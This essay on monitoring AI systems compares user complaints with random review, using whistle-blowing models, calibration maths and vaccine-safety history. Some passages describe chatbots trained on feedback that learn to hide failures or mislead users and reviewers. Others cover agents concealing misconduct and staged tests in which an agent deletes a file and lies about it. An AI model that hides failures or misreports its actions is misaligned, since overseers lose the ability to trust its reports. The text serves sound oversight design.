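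Suppose the authority investigates whenever the employee complains and never otherwise. An investigation then proves that the employee complained, so the official can threaten to punish the employee specifically for complaining. If the threat works, the employee stays silent, no investigation follows, and the official never has to carry it out. In the 2013 draft, Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this "silent corruption". An absence of complaints could mean that the official is honest or that he has intimidated the employee into silence.

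Their solution is to weaken the link between complaints and investigations. Suppose the authority investigates a random 30% of complaints, as well as 10% of cases in which nobody complained. Suppose also that the official initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the employee complained. After an investigation, he should raise his estimate to

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 43%

He still can't be confident that the employee complained. If he has threatened to retaliate after every investigation, he will sometimes have to punish an employee who obeyed him, and retaliating may harm him too. Threats are therefore less useful to him, and the employee is safer.

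The drawback is that the authority ignores 70% of complaints. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) suggests first getting people to complain, then increasing enforcement without making each intervention stronger evidence that someone complained. In the example, the authority could later investigate 90% of complaints and 30% of other cases. Complaints would still be three times as likely as silence to lead to an investigation, so the official's estimate would still rise only to 43%. The authority would act on three times as many complaints, but it would also have to pay for many more investigations of cases without a complaint.

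Harsh penalties can also discourage victims from reporting abuse. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person who can abuse several others, where each victim is more willing to report if she expects others to report too. If the penalty is large compared with what the abuser gains, someone who has abused one person has a reason to leave the others alone. A victim then expects to be the only one, which makes her less willing to report. Reports can become almost useless as evidence, and abuse becomes likely. Pei and Strulovici propose reducing the penalty, among other remedies.

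These models don't apply directly to the shop's chatbot, which can't punish a customer for complaining. They fit better when a person behind the system can retaliate. If only three employees use an AI tool and the technical team investigates it only after a complaint, their manager can infer from any investigation that one of them complained. Regular random reviews would give the complainer some cover, because an investigation would no longer prove that anyone had complained.

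A lack of complaints about an AI system is ambiguous even when nobody is threatened, because persuasive or flattering answers can also stop people from complaining. Ignoring some complaints at random would not help with this. Training a chatbot on a random 30% of complaints still rewards it for making failures less noticeable, only with less data. The other half of the economists' solution, random review, is more useful because it can find failures that nobody complained about. Training that also penalises those failures gives the chatbot less to gain from hiding them. However, the reviewers must be able to recognise the failures, or the training will favour answers that mislead reviewers as well as users.

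### Protecting reports from the system

The simplest protection is to keep the AI system out of the reporting process. A complaint button can appear next to the chatbot's replies but send the complaint and transcript directly to staff, so the chatbot cannot answer, summarise or reject the complaint. An outside organisation could receive complaints about a developer or a manager, as NASA receives reports for aviation.

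Hiding users' past complaints from the chatbot also makes sense, because it could otherwise use them to identify people who are likely to complain. This would only partly prevent unequal treatment, because the chatbot in the therapy experiment could recognise susceptible users from what it knew about their personalities.

An independent channel protects *t*, and may raise *q* if people trust it more, but it does not change *d*. In the example at the start, where users notice only 5% of 20,000 failures, even a perfectly independent channel would receive only 50 reports. A separate channel therefore works well when the complaint sorter is faulty, but does little about wrong answers that are convincing enough for users to miss.

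A second protection is to keep some feedback for measurement and never use it in training. A developer could choose 10% of users at random and exclude all their ratings and complaints from the training data. This would prevent the chatbot from learning those users' tastes, but an answer that misleads the other 90% will probably mislead them too. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the training, even though their judgements had played no part in it.

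The developer therefore needs other kinds of feedback, as well as feedback from other people. It could compare the system's answers with a written policy or ask an expert to check them. It could also contact users a month later, when some may have discovered that the advice was wrong. These users might report regrets they didn't have when they gave a thumbs up during the conversation, but those who still believe something false would remain satisfied.

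Rewarding models for correct answers during training should also help. When Wen and colleagues did this instead of rewarding answers that seemed correct, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often, though the dispute over their training code makes this result less certain too. The approach works only where someone can establish the right answer, which is much easier for questions about a returns policy than for advice about a relationship.

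A developer that keeps feedback out of training may still choose the version whose failures are hardest to see if it releases whichever one attracts the fewest complaints. Using the feedback only for occasional checks would reduce this risk but delay the discovery of new problems.

The developer can still use complaints to fix mistakes without rewarding the chatbot for receiving fewer of them. For example, if a customer reports that the chatbot gives the wrong returns period, an engineer can correct the document it consults and then ask the chatbot the same question again.

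## Using reports and tests together

An engineer who corrects the returns policy after one complaint doesn't know how many other customers got the wrong answer and said nothing. She can estimate both that number and the report sensitivity *s* by reading a random sample of conversations. Knowing *s* lets her learn more from complaints in later weeks.

### Measuring what reports miss

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 sessions in a week, and staff receive 100 confirmed reports of failures. Reviewers also read 2,000 sessions chosen at random and find failures in 20 of them. Then

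*p* ≈ 20 ÷ 2,000 = 1%

failures in the week ≈ 1,000,000 × 1% = 10,000

*s* ≈ 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1%

*Calibration* means using a random review to estimate *s*, the share of failures that get reported. If *s* is 1% and doesn't change the following week, 150 confirmed reports that week mean the chatbot probably failed about 15,000 times.

The 95% confidence interval for *p*, which accounts for chance variation in which 2,000 sessions were sampled, runs from about 0.6% to 1.5%. This gives a range of 6,100 to 15,400 failures for the week, and a range of 0.65% to 1.6% for *s*. Even at the top of the range for *s*, the reports missed more than 98% of failures.

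The uncertainty grows quickly for rarer failures. In every row of the table, the true value of *s* is 1% and reviewers read 2,000 sessions.

| True failures in the week | Confirmed reports | Failures found by reviewers | Estimated failures (95% interval) | Estimated *s* | Sessions needed to find about 20 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 6,100 to 15,400 | 0.65% to 1.6% | 2,000 |
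| 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 120 to 3,600 | 0.3% to 8% | 20,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 to 1,500 | 0.07% to 100% | 200,000 |

In the last row, the upper limit of 1,500 comes from the 3 ÷ *p* rule. The reviewers have learned almost nothing about *s*, because the one reported failure could be the only failure that week or one of more than a thousand.

An old value of *s* can also be badly misleading. The previous section described an update that doubled a chatbot's failures but halved its reports. A developer who still assumed *s* was 1% would see 50 reports and estimate 5,000 failures, when there were 20,000. The developer therefore has to remeasure *s* after every model update. This may be hard for an organisation that buys its AI from someone else. Participants in workshops described by Rao and colleagues named suppliers' rapid releases as a barrier to monitoring.

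The US inspectors who studied hospital reporting did this kind of calibration, but it took them years. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* describes a review of records for 770 randomly sampled Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. The inspectors then surveyed hospitals on whether their own systems had captured the harm. According to Advisory Board (2025), 154 hospitals returned the surveys in 2023, and the results came out in 2025. Hospitals may change slowly enough for a seven-year-old estimate to be of some use, but a chatbot's developer could have replaced the model many times in that period.

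### A separate value for each kind of failure

Vaccine researchers have measured *s* for several side effects, and the values vary widely. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020) estimated *s* in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* by dividing the rate of reports to VAERS by the rate of the same illness in health records. The records came from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American healthcare organisations that links patients' vaccinations to their later diagnoses. VAERS received reports of between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, depending on the vaccine. The paper also cites earlier estimates of 68% for polio caused by the oral polio vaccine and under 1% for rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

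The value of *s* can also depend on who is reporting. After the 2009 swine flu vaccine, VAERS received 3.35 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, per million vaccinated men aged 17 to 44 in the US military, compared with 0.93 per million for civilian men of the same age. Dividing each rate by the rate in health records gives an *s* of 55% for the military and 15% for civilians. Miller and colleagues suggest that the military's reporting policy may explain the difference, though the two rates are based on only five and eight reports.

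Some of their other estimates are just as fragile. They put *s* at 64% for Guillain-Barré syndrome after an HPV vaccine, but the health records contained only one case among 2.8 million doses. A second case would have halved the estimate to 32%.

A hospital that uses an AI scribe could also measure *d* and *q* separately. Dai, Raji and colleagues include the scribe's text and its edit history in the information a hospital could collect with each report. Suppose reviewers compare a random sample of drafts with recordings of the consultations and find 100 errors. If the doctors had corrected 60 of them and commented on 3 of those, then *d* is 60%, *q* is 5% and *s* is 3%. The hospital would then know that a simpler comment form could raise *s* considerably, since doctors already notice most errors.

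### Reviewing reported and unreported sessions separately

Random review wastes some information if people have already reported many of the failures. A better method is to divide the sessions into those that someone reported and those that nobody reported, review a sample of each, and weight each result by that group's share of use:

*p* = (share reported × failure rate among reported sessions) + (share unreported × failure rate among unreported sessions)

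Suppose the chatbot's users report 200 of its 1,000,000 sessions, and staff confirm a failure in 100 of these. Reviewers also read 2,000 of the other 999,800 sessions and find 20 failures. Then

*p* = 0.0002 × 50% + 0.9998 × 1% ≈ 1.01%

Combining the two samples without weights would give 120 failures in 2,200 sessions, or 5.5%. This is more than five times too high because reported sessions make up 9% of the sample but only 0.02% of use.

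The reports barely affect the answer in this example, but they help a great deal with failures that users report often. Suppose users report 5,000 sessions, staff confirm failures in 4,000 of them, and reviewers find 2 more failures in 2,000 unreported sessions. That implies about 1,000 unreported failures, so the total is about 5,000 and *s* is about 80%. The 95% interval for the total is about 4,100 to 7,600. If the reviewers had ignored the reports and found 10 failures in 2,000 sessions sampled from all sessions, the interval would have been about 2,400 to 9,200.

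If staff check only the reported sessions to save money, they will learn how many reports are true but not how many failures went unreported. The 999,800 unreported sessions could contain no failures or 100,000.

### Comparing two channels

*Capture–recapture* is a way to estimate how many failures both reports and tests have missed. Biologists developed it to count animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For AI failures, the two catches could be the failures that users report and those that an automated classifier flags.

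Suppose users report 100 failures and the classifier finds 400, of which 20 are the same failures. Users therefore reported 20 of the 400 failures that the classifier found, or 5%. If they reported 5% of all failures, the total is

100 × 400 ÷ 20 = 2,000

The method assumes that the classifier is no more likely to find the failures that users report than those they don't. This is doubtful, because users and the classifier both tend to catch the obvious failures. Suppose the chatbot fails 10,000 times, and 1,000 of the failures are obvious, such as replies in the wrong language. Users report 20% of the obvious failures and the classifier finds 50%, but neither catches any of the rest. There would be 200 reports, 500 classifier findings and about 100 in common, so the estimated total would be 200 × 500 ÷ 100 = 1,000, which leaves out the other 9,000 failures.

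The estimate can instead be too high if a case found by one channel is less likely to be found by the other. For example, staff may not report a failure when they can see that the classifier has already flagged it, which reduces the overlap. Failing to recognise that a report and a flag concern the same session has the same effect.

Random review doesn't favour easy cases, provided the reviewer can recognise the hard ones, so it would make an ideal second channel. But its overlap with the reports would usually be too small to use. If reviewers find 20 failures and *s* is 1%, they can expect only 0.2 of those failures to appear among the reports. The calibration described earlier avoids this problem because it compares totals rather than matching individual failures.

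### Turning a report into a permanent test

Reports can also tell testers where to look. After a customer complains that the chatbot gave her fourteen days to return a coat, the shop could do the following:

1. **Reproduce the failure.** An engineer asks the same question 60 times, because the chatbot may give the wrong answer only occasionally.
2. **Find its limits.** She changes one detail at a time, asking about shoes, sale items and gifts. If only sale items produce the wrong answer, the fault may lie in the document about sales.
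3. **Count the people affected.** She searches the transcripts for other customers who were told fourteen days, since the shop may owe them refunds.
4. **Fix it and test the fix** on questions she didn't use to find the fault.
5. **Keep the test.** The shop adds several versions of the question to its nightly script.

Step 2 matters because customers describe symptoms, which may point to the wrong cause. After step 5, the shop no longer depends on a customer to notice if the fault returns. After the April 2025 complaints, OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale when it promised to add sycophancy tests.

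Like any fixed test set, a script built from old complaints misses new kinds of mistake. The shop also has to update the expected answers when its policy changes, or the script will flag correct replies.

Reports from many people can suggest a hypothesis that no single report would. Dai, Raji and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which doctors' comments show that an AI scribe tends to make errors about medicines taken on a schedule. A hospital could test this with twenty scripted consultations, half of them involving such medicines. Dai, Raji and colleagues say pooled reporting complements other kinds of evaluation but cannot replace them.

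### A vaccine side effect that reports brought to light

Vaccine safety monitoring has combined reports and tests for decades. The best-known American case is RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials before the vaccine's release in August 1998, five of 10,054 infants who received a rotavirus vaccine developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it, as did one of 4,633 infants in the comparison group. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the manufacturer listed the condition as a possible side effect and a government advisory committee recommended watching for it.

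CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes what happened next. By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of the condition. Infants get it for other reasons too, at a rate of about 51 per 100,000 a year, so officials worked out how many cases to expect by chance. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses. Counting one week after each dose gives

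1,500,000 ÷ 52 × 51 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 15 cases

Only 11 of the reports concerned infants who had received those doses and fallen ill within a week. The vaccine would have looked harmless if VAERS had received every such case, but officials knew from earlier research that it misses many. If it had received fewer than about three-quarters of them, the true number was above 15. The timing was also suspicious, because 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. However, doctors may have been more likely to report an illness that came soon after a vaccination.

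The reports had therefore given researchers a precise hypothesis to test in health records that didn't depend on anyone suspecting the vaccine. At Kaiser Permanente in northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infants a year, compared with 45 among infants who had never received the vaccine. In Minnesota the rate in the week after a dose was 292. These rates were alarming, but they were based on one infant in California and three in Minnesota, and neither result was statistically significant. On 16 July the CDC nevertheless recommended postponing use of the vaccine until at least November, because three imperfect sources pointed to the same risk and waiting would do little harm outside the rotavirus season.

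A larger study, *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001), compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 similar infants who didn't. The odds of developing it were about 22 times as high 3 to 14 days after the first dose (95% confidence interval 10 to 49). The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the risk at one or two extra cases for every 10,000 vaccinated infants, so only one or two extra cases would have been expected in the original trials.

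*Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) later used capture–recapture to estimate how much VAERS had missed. It matched VAERS reports with cases from two studies of the vaccine, found 35 matches among 84 cases, and estimated *s* at 47%. This is probably far higher than *s* was when officials had to decide. Only 15 reports had arrived by early July, equal to about 18% of the 84 cases. Many of the 35 matched reports must therefore have come in later, when the warning had made doctors and parents look for the condition.

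The discovery also led to lasting tests. According to *Childhood Intussusception*, the two rotavirus vaccines that replaced RotaShield went through large trials that ruled out a similar risk. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* describes the monitoring that followed in the United States. By September 2007, VAERS had received 160 reports of the condition after one of the new vaccines. This was no more than expected overall, but the cases again clustered in the first week after vaccination. Two studies of health records, covering vaccinations up to 2008 and 2010, found no increase in risk. Later studies in several countries found an increase of about one or two cases per 100,000 infants. The early studies could rule out a risk as large as RotaShield's, but apparently not one a tenth as large. A targeted test that finds nothing is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a pattern in the reports,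 unless the test was large enough to detect a problem of the size that matters.

Regulators still combine these sources. In January 2025 the FDA required a warning about Guillain-Barré syndrome on two vaccines against RSV, a respiratory virus. It cited clinical trials, VAERS reports and its own study of insurance records. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Warning for Guillain-Barré Syndrome in Prescribing Information for RSV Vaccines* notes that the agency considered the evidence insufficient to prove that the vaccines caused the syndrome.

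AI developers can repeat the same test 60 times, a great advantage over vaccine researchers, who can't keep giving the same infant the same dose. But developers often have nothing like a hospital record, which would include a blocked bowel whether or not anyone blamed the vaccine. If a chatbot gives bad advice, the transcript may be the only evidence, and someone has to recognise that the advice was bad.

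### When reports can replace some testing

An organisation that relies on reports accepts that some failures will happen before it hears of the problem, and more will happen while it works on a fix. If each failure has the same chance *s* of leading to a report, the first report comes, on average, with failure number 1 ÷ *s*. If the organisation acts on that report, then

expected failures before a fix ≈ 1 ÷ *s* + (failures per day × days needed to respond)

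The first report arrives after about five failures when *s* is 20%, and after about 200 when *s* is 0.5%. Reports can safely replace some testing when that many failures would be tolerable, which depends on five conditions.

- **People can see the failure.** Otherwise *s* is close to zero and the first term has no limit.
- **The harm is reversible.** A refund can make up for a wrong returns period, but nothing makes up for a fatal dose.
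- **There are many independent reporters.** One physician wrote almost a third of the San Francisco comments about an AI scribe, so comments there could fall by a third if that physician went on holiday.
- **The organisation has measured *s*, and it is stable.** Otherwise a quiet week could mean fewer failures or fewer people noticing them.
- **The organisation responds quickly.** Hospitals often don't. Fierce Healthcare reports that, among 48 harm events that hospitals had captured and inspectors had enough information about, hospitals had investigated only 17.

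The table applies these conditions to three kinds of failure.

| Condition | Formatting fault, such as an unreadable table | Wrong medical advice | Misconduct that an agent conceals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can see it | Yes, immediately | Only those with medical knowledge, or after harm | No, unless an outsider is affected and notices |
| The harm is reversible | Yes | Sometimes not | Often not |
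| Many independent reporters | Yes | Many users, but few who can judge | Few or none |
| *s* is measurable and stable | Yes, with a small review | With effort, and it may fall as answers become more convincing | Probably not, because confirmed cases are too rare |
| A quick response is possible | Usually | Yes, but some users may already have acted on the advice | Only after someone discovers it |

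Monitoring for formatting faults can rely mainly on reports. If *s* is 20% and the chatbot has 1,000,000 sessions a week, reports reveal as many faults as a review of 200,000 sessions would. For medical advice, reports are valuable clues but not a reason to test less. Reports of concealed misconduct are useful, as Hugging Face's experience shows, but their absence is almost no evidence that an agent has behaved well.

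### Dividing a fixed review budget

Suppose the organisation can pay for 100 hours of human review a week. A better rule than dividing them by number of complaints is to use each hour where it is likely to prevent the most harm that reports would have missed. Dividing by complaints would put most of the hours into formatting faults, which need them least. Here is one possible division, with invented reviewing times.

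| Failure | Hours | Sessions reviewed | What the review can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting faults | 5 | 600 random sessions, at 30 seconds each | Finds about 24 faults in four weeks if 1% of sessions have one, enough for a rough estimate of *s* |
| Wrong medical advice | 45 | 450 random medical sessions, at 6 minutes each, read by a clinician | Has a 95% chance of catching an error that affects 1 medical session in 150 |
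| Concealed misconduct | 50 | 60 agent sessions that an automated monitor has flagged and 40 random unflagged ones, at 30 minutes each | Shows how often the flags are right, but could easily miss misconduct in fewer than 1 unflagged session in 13 |

The division should change with circumstances. In the first week after a model update, reviewers could read 2,000 ordinary sessions to remeasure *s* for formatting faults, which would take about 17 hours. If the clinician finds several dangerous errors about one medicine, the next week's medical hours should go mostly to sessions about that medicine, with some random sessions included so that she can still notice other problems.

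Looking for misconduct takes the largest share of the hours but gives the least certainty. Reading 40 random sessions a week would take years to find an agent that misbehaves once in 10,000 sessions. The organisation therefore depends on the automated monitor, and some of the 50 hours may be better spent testing it. Staff could stage 50 sessions in which an agent deletes a file and lies about it, mix them with real ones, and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 40, it catches about 80% of this kind of misconduct. It may do much worse with kinds the staff didn't think of, so they should also check what some agents say they did against independent records.
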